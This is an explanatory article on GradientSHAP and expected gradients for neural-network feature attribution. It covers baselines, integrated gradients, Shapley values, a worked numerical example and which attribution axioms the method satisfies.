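# GradientSHAP: attributing a model's output to its inputs with gradients and sampled baselines

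## Gradients, baselines and Shapley values

GradientSHAP explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by assigning each input feature a share of the model's output. The model must have derivatives, so in practice it is usually a neural network. The method picks reference inputs at random, takes derivatives at random points on the straight lines between them and the input being explained, and averages the results. This average estimates a quantity called expected gradients. GradientSHAP combines integrated gradients, a 2017 technique that turns derivatives into shares of an output, with the Shapley value, a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants.

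### Attributing an output to features

Here, a model is a function $f$ that takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$, called features, and returns one number. A house-price model might take floor area and age and return a price. An image classifier returns one score per class, so a user who wants an explanation first picks a class and lets $f$ be its score. An attribution is a number for one feature, its share of the output. It is negative if the feature lowered the output.

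The model alone does not determine these numbers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there are $d$ unknown shares and only one prediction to divide, so infinitely many divisions add up correctly. Researchers narrow the choice by specifying properties (axioms) that a sensible division should have.

Linear models are the easy case. Suppose a model prices a house at 50,000 plus 3,000 per square metre minus 1,000 per year of age. For a house of 100 square metres, multiplying the coefficient by the value gives floor area a share of 300,000. As Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) observe of linear models generally in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, multiplying by the raw value measures the feature against zero, which here means a house with no floor area. If the baseline is instead a house of 80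 square metres, the share is 60,000, which is also correct but answers a different question.

### Where the gradient fails

A neural network has no single coefficient for each feature. The nearest equivalent is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$. Each is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes by a tiny amount and the other features stay fixed. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of coefficients. For a network, it gives the coefficients of the linear function that best matches the network close to $x$. Computing the gradient takes little compute, because one backward pass, the same operation used in training, yields all the partial derivatives together. The gradient is therefore a natural explanation to try, as is the gradient times the feature's value, by analogy with the linear case.

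Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a very small example of what goes wrong. Take a model with one feature,

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x).$$

The output rises with slope 1 until $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that, so it increases from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 2$. The model has only one feature, so that feature must account for the whole increase. But the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, and multiplying it by the feature's value of 2 still gives an attribution of 0.

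This is usually called saturation, and it also occurs in real models. Many classifiers end in a function that maps a score to the range from 0 to 1. For the commonly used logistic function, the slope at an output of $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at an output of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. The gradient of the probability therefore tends to shrink where the model is most confident, and those are often the predictions people want explained.

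The derivative at $x = 2$ is correctly zero, because a small change to the input there would not change the output. But attributing the output means explaining why it is 1 when it might have been 0, and that requires specifying what the input might have been instead.

### Baselines and integrated gradients

That alternative input is the baseline, written $b$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan suggest a black image for image networks and, for text networks, a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that encode the words. They use a baseline because people assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. With a baseline, the amount to divide among the features is $f(x) - f(b)$.

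Integrated gradients divides it by walking from $b$ to $x$ in a straight line and collecting gradients on the way. Let $\alpha$ run from 0 to 1, so that $b + \alpha(x - b)$ is the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along. The attribution for feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, b) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + \alpha(x - b)\bigr)\, d\alpha.$$

The integral is the average of the partial derivative along the line, and the factor in front is the change in the feature's value from $b$ to $x$. A feature with the same value in $x$ and $b$ therefore gets an attribution of 0.

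For the saturated function with $x = 2$ and $b = 0$, the point at position $\alpha$ is $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path, where the point lies below 1, and 0 over the second half, where it lies above 1. The average gradient is therefore $1/2$. Multiplying it by the feature's change of 2 gives an attribution of $2 \times 1/2 = 1$, which equals the full rise in the function's output. The average includes the slope before the function flattens, which the gradient at the input misses.

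When two features interact, the method also has to divide their joint effect between them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the example $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. The line from the baseline $(0, 0)$ to this input consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the derivative with respect to either feature is $\alpha$. Each feature therefore receives $\int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = 1/2$, though a different baseline can change this split.

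For a real network, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the result within 5 percent of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to roughly $f(x) - f(b)$, a property known as completeness, and using more points if they don't.

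### The Shapley value

Shapley's rule comes from cooperative game theory and doesn't use gradients. A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a function $v$ that gives the worth $v(S)$ of every group $S$ of players, including the empty group. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees turn up. The problem is how to divide the full staff's profit among the employees, given the profit for every possible group.

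One could pay each employee what the profit rises by when she joins. The trouble is that the rise depends on who is already there. Shapley's solution is to consider every order in which the players could arrive, note what each adds on arrival, and average. For player $i$ in a game with $d$ players this comes to

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

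where $N$ is the set of all players and $|S|$ the number of players in $S$. The bracket is what $i$ adds to the group $S$. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$: they can arrange themselves in $|S|!$ ways, the players after $i$ in $(d - |S| - 1)!$ ways, and there are $d!$ orders altogether.

Take two players, with $v(1) = 1$, $v(2) = 2$, $v(1,2) = 5$, and 0 for the empty group.

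| Order of arrival | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| 2, then 1 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 3 |

The Shapley values are 2 and 3, which add up to 5. The players would make 1 and 2 on their own, so working together brings an extra 2, which the rule splits evenly. Shapley proved that no other rule for games of this kind satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, and this is a large part of the rule's appeal.

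### Turning a model into a game

To apply Shapley values to a model, we treat the features as the players and the prediction as the profit. We also need to define the function $v$ for every group of features, including groups with most of the features missing. Present features can keep their values from $x$, but a neural network cannot run with half its inputs blank. We therefore have to choose what to substitute for the absent features, and this choice strongly affects the attributions.

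The simplest decision is to fill the gaps from a baseline: $v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$, meaning that features in $S$ come from the input and the rest from $b$. For instance, the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, with input $(1, 1)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$, produces exactly the game in the table. Feature 1 alone gives $f(1, 0) = 1$, feature 2 alone gives $f(0, 1) = 2$, both give 5, and the attributions are 2 and 3. (When $f(b)$ is not zero, the values add up to $f(x) - f(b)$.)

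A single baseline may be hard to justify, so many users draw baselines from a dataset and average over them:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{b}\bigl[f(x_S, b_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

This is the interventional value function, which some writers call marginal. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) calls the resulting attributions random-baseline Shapley values. The word "interventional" comes from causal inference, where an intervention sets one quantity by hand and leaves the others as they were.

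The main alternative is the conditional value function, $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, where $X$ is a random input from the data. It also averages over the absent features, but only over inputs that match $x$ on the present ones. Suppose floor area is present, at 300 square metres, and the number of bedrooms is absent. The conditional average uses the bedroom counts of houses that size. The interventional average uses the bedroom counts of all houses, so it includes the model's predicted price for a 300-square-metre house with one bedroom. The two functions are equal when the features are statistically independent, which is rare in real data.

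Both versions appear in the paper that gave SHAP its name (for SHapley Additive exPlanations), Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They treat an explanation as a small model in its own right,

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i} \phi_i z_i,$$

in which $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. They showed that six existing explanation methods have this form, and argued that once the game is fixed, three conditions leave the Shapley values as the only acceptable $\phi_i$. For the game they chose the conditional expectation. But conditional expectations are hard to compute, since a dataset may hold no other house of exactly 300 square metres, and so they approximated: assume that the features are independent, and use the interventional average instead. SHAP was thus conditional by definition and interventional in much of its practice.

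Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, replied that the approximation had been right all along. Their example is the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which takes two binary inputs and ignores the second. In the data, the second input is always a copy of the first, and each value occurs half the time. For the input $(1, 1)$, the conditional function gives the empty group a value of $1/2$ and every other group a value of 1, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. The Shapley values are then $1/4$ each, so half the credit goes to an input that the model never uses. Under the interventional function, feature 2 alone has the same value as the empty group, $1/2$, and the Shapley values are $1/2$ and 0. Janzing and colleagues argue that the inputs of a program cause its output, so one should find out what an input does by setting it by hand, which leaves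 the distribution of the other inputs unchanged.

The drawback of the interventional function is that it runs the model on combinations that the data would never produce, such as $(1, 0)$ here or the one-bedroom mansion above, and a model's behaviour on such off-manifold inputs may have little to do with anything it learned. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, accept both complaints and say that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then reset each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one after another. The interventional ranking cut the predicted risk much faster. This was to be expected, because for a linear model like theirs, the interventional value of a feature is the change that resetting it to the average would make. The conditional function did better in their other test, which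 used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 because it spreads credit to genes that the model had dropped in favour of correlated ones. So someone studying the disease may prefer conditional values, but interventional values are generally better for understanding the model. GradientSHAP is on the interventional side, since it draws its baselines without regard to the input.

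### The cost of exact values

The Shapley formula uses the worth of every group, whichever function one picks. Each feature is either in or out, so $d$ features form $2^d$ groups, and each added feature doubles the number. Twenty features form 1,048,576 groups. If each group's worth is itself an average over 100 baselines, that requires about 100 million runs of the model. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features.

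Some models have a structure that allows a shortcut. For linear models, the interventional value is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, and for ensembles of decision trees, an exact algorithm avoids listing the groups. For models in general, one can average over randomly sampled orders of arrival, which converges to the right answer as the number of samples grows. Even this is slow when there are many features. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features if each pixel counts as one, and a single order takes about 10,000 runs of the network, one for each pixel as it switches from baseline to input. Sundararajan and colleagues compare this with the 20 to 300 gradient evaluations that integrated gradients needs, each of which covers all the pixels at once, though the resulting attributions can differ from the Shapley values.

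## How GradientSHAP computes an attribution

Integrated gradients gives no credit to a feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline. Erion, Janizek and colleagues point out in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) that, with the usual black baseline for photographs, black pixels get no credit, however much the network relies on them. With a white baseline, white pixels would get none. Since it is often unclear which value would represent "unknown", Erion and colleagues use many values from a dataset instead of a single one, as the interventional Shapley value does.

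### From two integrals to one average

The direct way to use many baselines is to compute integrated gradients for each of them and average the results. If $p(b)$ is the probability density of the baseline distribution, this gives

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \int \mathrm{IG}_i(x, b)\, p(b)\, db = \int \left( (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + \alpha(x - b)\bigr)\, d\alpha \right) p(b)\, db.$$

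This quantity is called expected gradients. The inner integral runs along the line from one baseline to the input, and the outer integral runs over the baselines. When the baselines are the rows of a dataset, the outer integral is the average over those rows, so a user could compute expected gradients almost exactly. But with 50,000 training images and 100 points on each line, explaining one prediction would take 5 million gradients.

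Erion and colleagues avoid this by treating both integrals as expected values. The outer integral weights each baseline by its probability, so it is an expected value over $b$ by definition. The inner integral gives every position between 0 and 1 the same weight, so it is the expected value over a position $\alpha$ drawn uniformly from that range. The factor $x_i - b_i$ does not depend on $\alpha$ and can move inside the inner integral. If $\alpha$ is also independent of $b$, the two expected values combine into one, taken over pairs:

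$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{b,\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - b_i)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + \alpha(x - b)\bigr)\right].$$

Rewriting the nested average as an expected value over pairs introduces no approximation. With the nested form, one would naturally finish one line before starting the next, whereas the expected value can be estimated from random pairs, each with its own baseline. With a budget of 200 gradients, using 100 points per line covers two baselines, while drawing 200 separate pairs covers up to 200.

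Integrated gradients is the special case of expected gradients in which the baseline distribution puts all its weight on a single baseline, as Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues note in *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021). The sampling version then differs from the usual calculation only in using random rather than evenly spaced points on the line between the baseline and the input.

### The algorithm

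GradientSHAP replaces the expected value with an average over $n$ draws. Draw $j$ consists of a baseline $b^{(j)}$ and a position $\alpha^{(j)}$, and the estimate for feature $i$ is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{EG}}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \bigl(x_i - b_i^{(j)}\bigr)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b^{(j)} + \alpha^{(j)}(x - b^{(j)})\bigr).$$

In a program, each draw goes as follows.

1. Pick a baseline $b$ at random, usually a row of a dataset.
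2. Pick a position $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
3. Blend the two inputs to get the point $b + \alpha(x - b)$. At $\alpha = 0.25$ this is three quarters baseline and one quarter input.
4. Run the model on the blend, and run a backward pass from the chosen output to get the partial derivatives for all features.
5. Multiply each partial derivative by that feature's change, $x_i - b_i$, and add the product to the feature's running total.

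After $n$ draws, dividing the totals by $n$ gives the attributions. (Some software also adds random noise to the input before blending.)

Each draw uses the same position for all features. If each feature had its own position, the blend would generally not lie on the line between baseline and input, and the average would no longer estimate the integral above.

Step 5 multiplies by the whole distance from baseline to input, $x_i - b_i$, even when the blend lies close to one end, because the integral runs over $\alpha$. Feature $i$ covers this distance at a constant rate as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, so $x_i - b_i$ is its rate of change with respect to $\alpha$. Multiplying that rate by the partial derivative gives the rate at which feature $i$ is changing the output at that position. The sum of these rates over all features is the slope of the output along the line, which can be used to check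 a hand calculation.

Each draw's product has expected value $\mathrm{EG}_i(x)$, so the average is an unbiased estimate of $\mathrm{EG}_i(x)$ for any number of draws. An average of ten draws varies more than an average of ten thousand.

### What it costs and what it requires

GradientSHAP computes one gradient per draw, and each gradient covers every feature. Mei and Lin compare it with other methods in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), a paper on explaining why a bank's forecast of its credit losses has changed since the previous run. Sampling $B$ orders of arrival for $k$ inputs takes about $B(k - 1)$ runs of the forecasting system, and exact Shapley values take exponentially many. GradientSHAP takes $n$ gradients, regardless of $k$.

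Computing a gradient takes a few times as much computation as a plain run, so for the 10,000-pixel image of the previous section, 200 draws still take less computation than a single order of arrival. But 200 draws may not be enough. Mei and Lin warn that the number must rise when the baselines or the gradients vary a lot. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), which works with image classifiers, reports that expected gradients converges more slowly than integrated gradients for the same number of samples, because the samples have to cover the baselines as well as the line.

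A backward pass computes the gradients of one output with respect to all the features, so explaining every score of a classifier with 1,000 classes takes 1,000 backward passes per draw. The SHAP software library, which accompanies Lundberg and Lee's paper, therefore lets users explain only the highest-scoring classes.

The method also needs informative derivatives, which not every model has. Suppose a house-price model adds 20,000 to the price of any house above 100 square metres and uses floor area in no other way. The derivative with respect to floor area is 0 on both sides of the threshold and undefined at it. A random point on the line will practically never hit the threshold, so every draw contributes 0. Floor area therefore gets an attribution of 0, however many draws are taken, even though it alone caused the jump. Models built from decision trees consist entirely of such steps. Mei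 and Lin also find such steps in banking, where risk models often sort balances and other continuous quantities into buckets.

Another difficulty is that some inputs have no sensible halfway point between old and new. For example, this year's loan portfolio may hold different loans from last year's, and a new version of a model may have different code. One suggestion is to use Shapley values for these inputs, because computing them only requires switching each input from old to new, and to keep gradients for inputs that vary smoothly.

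### A worked example

Take the model

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2^2$$

and the input $(2, 1)$, where the output is $2 \times 1^2 = 2$. There are two baselines with equal weight, $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. The output is 0 at one and 1 at the other, so the mean baseline output is 0.5, and the attributions have $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$ to divide. The partial derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = x_2^2, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2} = 2 x_1 x_2.$$

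Suppose the first draw picks the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the position 0.5. The blend is halfway between $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$, at $(1, 0.5)$. The partial derivatives there are $0.5^2 = 0.25$ and $2 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 1$. Feature 1 changes by 2 between baseline and input, so its contribution is $2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$. Feature 2 changes by 1 and contributes $1 \times 1 = 1$.

To check this against the slope, note that the output on this line is $f(2\alpha, \alpha) = 2\alpha^3$. Its slope is $6\alpha^2$, which is 1.5 at the halfway point, and $0.5 + 1$ is indeed 1.5. (It is a coincidence that this equals the total to be divided. At position 0.9 on the same line the slope is 4.86.)

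Here is that draw with three more.

| Baseline | Position | Blend | Gradient | Contribution of $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | (0.25, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0.3 | (1.3, 1) | (1, 2.6) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0.9 | (1.8, 0.9) | (0.81, 3.24) | 1.62 | 3.24 |
| (1, 1) | 0.6 | (1.6, 1) | (1, 3.2) | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | | | 1.03 | 1.06 |

The model is more sensitive to feature 2 than to feature 1, but with the baseline $(1, 1)$, feature 2 contributes nothing because its value is 1 in both the baseline and the input. The same thing happened with the black pixel, but here it happens in only half of the draws.

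The model is simple enough to work out the exact expected gradients. On the line from $(0, 0)$ the blend is $(2\alpha, \alpha)$, so the partial derivatives are $\alpha^2$ and $4\alpha^2$. Integrated gradients for this baseline are

$$2 \int_0^1 \alpha^2\, d\alpha = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad 1 \times \int_0^1 4\alpha^2\, d\alpha = \frac{4}{3}.$$

They add up to 2, the rise in output from this baseline. On the line from $(1, 1)$ the blend is $(1 + \alpha, 1)$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 1 all the way along, and feature 1 changes by 1, so it gets 1. Feature 2 gets 0. Averaging over the two baselines gives

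$$\mathrm{EG}_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2}{3} + 1\right) = \frac{5}{6}, \qquad \mathrm{EG}_2 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{4}{3} + 0\right) = \frac{2}{3}.$$

The sum is $5/6 + 4/6 = 1.5$, as it should be. (The random-baseline Shapley values for the same set-up are 1 and 1/2, which have the same total but a different split.)

The four draws in the table give attributions of 1.03 for feature 1 and 1.06 for feature 2. Both are too high, and feature 1 should have the larger one. Most of the error comes from the draw at position 0.9, where the gradient is steep. Four draws are far too few, even for a model with two features.

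### Where the method and its names come from

Integrated gradients and SHAP both date from 2017, and their combination seems to have been released as software before anyone described it in a paper. SHAP's *Release notes* for version 0.19.3, dated 7 July 2018, announce a "fully functional" GradientExplainer. The entry gives no formula, so the 2018 code may have differed from today's. According to SHAP's current documentation, GradientExplainer computes expected gradients, averaging over a dataset to bring integrated gradients closer to SHAP values.

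Erion and colleagues posted their preprint in June 2019, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2021. Lundberg, one of the five authors, worked on the software too. Erion and colleagues also wanted to compute attributions at every step of training a network. Integrated gradients would have been too slow for that because it may need hundreds of gradients for each example.

The introductory page of SHAP lists a third ingredient, SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to an input several times and averages the resulting explanations. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows the connection by making each baseline a noisy copy of the input, $b = x + \varepsilon$. The blend is then $x + (1 - \alpha)\varepsilon$, the input plus a fraction of the noise, so the method averages gradients around the input much as SmoothGrad does. However, SmoothGrad always adds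 the full noise. Its variant that multiplies gradients by values also uses the noisy input as the multiplier, while expected gradients uses the difference between input and baseline.

GradientShap is a class in Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch. As in the steps above, its code picks a random baseline and a random position, computes the gradient, and multiplies it by the input minus the baseline. The documentation credits the implementation by SHAP's primary author and cites Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper for the theory.

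The 2017 paper in that citation doesn't describe GradientSHAP. Its main text covers six ways of approximating SHAP values. Shapley sampling and Kernel SHAP work for any model, and Kernel SHAP does so by fitting a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs for different groups of features. Linear, Low-Order, Max and Deep SHAP rely on particular model structures or simplifying assumptions. None of the six averages gradients at random points, and the paper's reference list doesn't include integrated gradients. Deep SHAP is the most similar to GradientSHAP because it also works backwards through a network, but it uses ratios of finite changes instead of derivatives. The 2017 paper does provide the SHAP values that GradientSHAP approximates, and the two assumptions that Captum uses to justify the approximation, independent features and linearity. The paper by Erion and colleagues is the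 one to cite for the estimator itself.

Recent papers differ on which source they cite for GradientSHAP and on what the name refers to. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) cites Lundberg and Lee when it introduces the method. *X-CAL* (2026), which explains neural networks for fluid mechanics, takes the formula from Erion and colleagues and treats GradientSHAP as the sampling estimate of it. Mei and Lin use the name for both the exact expected value and the estimate.

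From here on, "expected gradients" means the exact average over baselines and positions, which depends only on the model, the input and the baseline distribution. "GradientSHAP" means the estimate of that average from a finite number of random draws, so it generally changes with the draws. In the worked example, the expected gradients value for $x_1$ is 5/6, and 1.03 is one GradientSHAP estimate of it.

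## Which axioms the attributions satisfy

In the worked example, expected gradients gave 5/6 to one feature and 2/3 to the other, but we can't check these shares against anything in the model. Experiments don't easily settle whether they are right either. If a classifier's score drops after we delete the top-ranked pixels, those pixels may have mattered, or the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that separates these cases, so they turned to axioms, because one can prove that a method satisfies an axiom without any data. Erion and colleagues claim five axioms for expected gradients. All five hold, but symmetry needs a condition they leave out.

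### Axioms that carry over unchanged

Implementation invariance means that two networks with equal outputs on every input get equal attributions. This matters because different sets of weights can compute the same function, and chance may decide which set training arrives at. Expected gradients satisfies this axiom because its formula depends on the network only through its partial derivatives, which are the same for any two networks that compute the same function.

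Methods that replace derivatives with ratios of finite changes can lack implementation invariance. Sundararajan and Najmi apply Deep SHAP to the model $x_1 x_2 x_3$, with input $(1, 1, 1)$ and a baseline of zeros. If the network multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ first, the attributions are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ first, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Integrating gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input gives each feature $\int_0^1 \alpha^2\, d\alpha = 1/3$ in both cases.

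An exception arises where a function has a kink. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with input $(1, 1)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$. The two features are equal along the whole line from baseline to input, so the partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on it. Software returns a number anyway. Networks usually build a maximum from the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, and software commonly takes its slope at 0 to be 0. Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ gives all the credit to feature 2, while $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1$, which is the same function, gives it all to feature 1. A continuous baseline distribution removes this problem, since the line from a random baseline practically never runs along the kink.

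The next axiom, often called dummy, is that a feature the model doesn't use gets an attribution of 0. If changing $x_i$ never changes the output, then $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is 0 everywhere, so every draw contributes 0 and even a one-draw estimate satisfies the axiom. Conditional Shapley values can give unused features nonzero attributions, and Sundararajan and Najmi found this for all seven features that a linear diabetes model didn't use.

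Linearity concerns combined models. If $h = a f + c g$ for constants $a$ and $c$, then

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x; h) = a\,\mathrm{EG}_i(x; f) + c\,\mathrm{EG}_i(x; g),$$

because derivatives and averages both have this property. When an ensemble averages the outputs of two networks, its attributions are therefore the averages of theirs, provided that both use the same baseline distribution. The output also has to be the one that the ensemble averages. If it averages probabilities, attributions for the log-odds generally don't average.

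### Completeness against an average

For a single baseline, the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(b)$ because they sum to the integral of the output's slope along the line. Averaging both sides over the baselines gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathrm{EG}_i(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_b[f(b)].$$

This holds for the exact average but only approximately for a finite number of draws. It also requires a model without jumps, because gradients don't capture a jump like the one in the house-price model with a size threshold.

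With a single baseline, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing one whose output is near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the output itself. With a dataset of baselines, the output is instead compared with the mean output over the dataset, which may not be the output for any single baseline. For example, a classifier that confidently separates equal numbers of cats and dogs gives almost every photograph a dog probability near 0 or 1, but the mean is about 0.5. The attributions for a photograph of a dog then add up to about 0.5, as if the baseline were a single photograph with a dog probability of 0.5.

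Averaging the baselines does not recover a single reference input either. In the worked example, the mean baseline is $(0.5, 0.5)$, where the output is $0.5 \times 0.5^2 = 0.125$, but the mean output over the baselines is 0.5. Each attribution combines comparisons with different baselines, and an input whose output equals the mean can still have large attributions that cancel.

### Symmetry and credit for a lone change

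Suppose swapping the values of features $i$ and $j$ never changes the model's output. For a single baseline, symmetry then requires the two features to get equal attributions if their input values are equal ($x_i = x_j$) and their baseline values are equal ($b_i = b_j$). Integrated gradients treats the features alike only when both equalities hold. Erion and colleagues argue that averaging symmetric functions gives a symmetric function, but they mention only the equal input values.

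Both partial derivatives of $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2$ are always 1, so $\mathrm{EG}_i = x_i - \mathbb{E}[b_i]$. If the input is $(1, 1)$ and the baselines have mean 0 for feature 1 and mean 1 for feature 2, feature 1 gets $1 - 0 = 1$ and feature 2 gets $1 - 1 = 0$, although the two features have the same value and are interchangeable in $f$.

This isn't necessarily a defect. Suppose the model adds a student's marks in two exams, and she scored 70 in both. If the class averages were 50 and 70, her attributions are 20 and 0, which is a sensible account of how she differs from the class.

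*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) gives the missing condition. The two features must be exchangeable in the baselines, meaning that swapping them in every baseline leaves the distribution unchanged. The proof swaps the two features everywhere, which leaves the model, the input and the baseline distribution unchanged but exchanges $\mathrm{EG}_i$ and $\mathrm{EG}_j$, so they must be equal. Sundararajan and Najmi had already noted that random-baseline Shapley values also need a symmetric distribution.

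Two symmetric features with equal input values can receive different attributions even when their baseline means are equal. An example is $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 + x_2)^2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, with baselines $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ equally likely, so that both features have a baseline mean of 0. Both partial derivatives are $2(x_1 + x_2)$.

| Baseline | Average derivative on the line | Credit for $x_1$ | Credit for $x_2$ |
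|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0 × 3 = 0 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Average | | 1 | 2 |

In real data, few pairs of features are exactly exchangeable, so the symmetry axiom rarely applies to expected gradients with a dataset of baselines.

Sundararajan and colleagues also proposed sensitivity(a), an axiom that Erion and colleagues don't list. It requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients fail this on the saturated function. Integrated gradients satisfies it because the unchanged features get 0, so by completeness the remaining feature gets all of $f(x) - f(b)$.

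The axiom compares the input with one particular baseline, so it doesn't directly apply to a distribution of baselines. Baselines from a dataset usually differ from the input in many features at once. Even when they differ in only one, the attributions from different baselines can cancel. For example, suppose $f(x) = x$, the input is 0, and the baselines $-1$ and $1$ are equally likely. Integrated gradients gives the model's only feature 1 for the first baseline and $-1$ for the second, so expected gradients gives it 0.

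Lundstrom and colleagues restate the axiom using the model's mean output over the baselines. If the baselines match the input in every feature except $i$, and the mean output differs from $f(x)$, then feature $i$ must get a non-zero attribution. Expected gradients satisfies this version, by the same argument from completeness. In the example with baselines $-1$ and $1$, the mean output equals $f(x)$, so the restated axiom doesn't apply.

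### Do the axioms single out one method?

Many methods could share these properties, so the axioms justify a particular method only if they rule out the alternatives. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that they do so for integrated gradients. Their argument starts from path methods, which integrate the gradient along any chosen curve $\gamma(t)$ from the baseline to the input:

$$A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\gamma(t)\bigr)\, \gamma_i'(t)\, dt.$$

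A path method integrates the model's gradients along a curve from a baseline to the input. Integrated gradients is the path method whose curve is a straight line. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" claims that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that integrated gradients is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry.

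The claim about path methods relied on a theorem that Eric Friedman published in 2004 about how to share a project's cost. In that setting, higher demand never lowers the cost, and nobody pays a negative share. The theorem concerns averages of monotone paths, on which each feature moves only towards its final value. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, so attributions must be allowed to be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the theorem does not carry over to this case.

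Their counterexample is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 0)$. The path goes through $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. The output stays at 0 as $x_2$ rises to 1. Then $x_1$ rises to 1 and the output rises by 1, so feature 1 gets an attribution of 1. Finally, $x_2$ falls back to 0 and the output falls by 1, so feature 2 gets $-1$. This method satisfies all four axioms, but no average of monotone paths could give a negative attribution here, because the function never falls when a feature rises. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether every method that satisfies the four axioms is an average of paths of some kind.

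They repair the claim by adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls on any monotone path from the baseline to the input, no attribution may be negative. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. For networks with kinks, the result also requires that the paths not run along the kinks. This family is still large. As Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged, it includes the single-baseline Shapley value, which averages over paths that switch one feature at a time and also satisfies symmetry.

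In 2021, Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas found that the claim about symmetry had a gap too. Symmetry constrains a path only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. A method can therefore satisfy symmetry by using the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn closed these gaps with further axioms. Each row of the table gives a set that only integrated gradients satisfies.

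| Methods considered | Axioms |
|---|---|
| Those that use one monotone path | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All single-baseline methods | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
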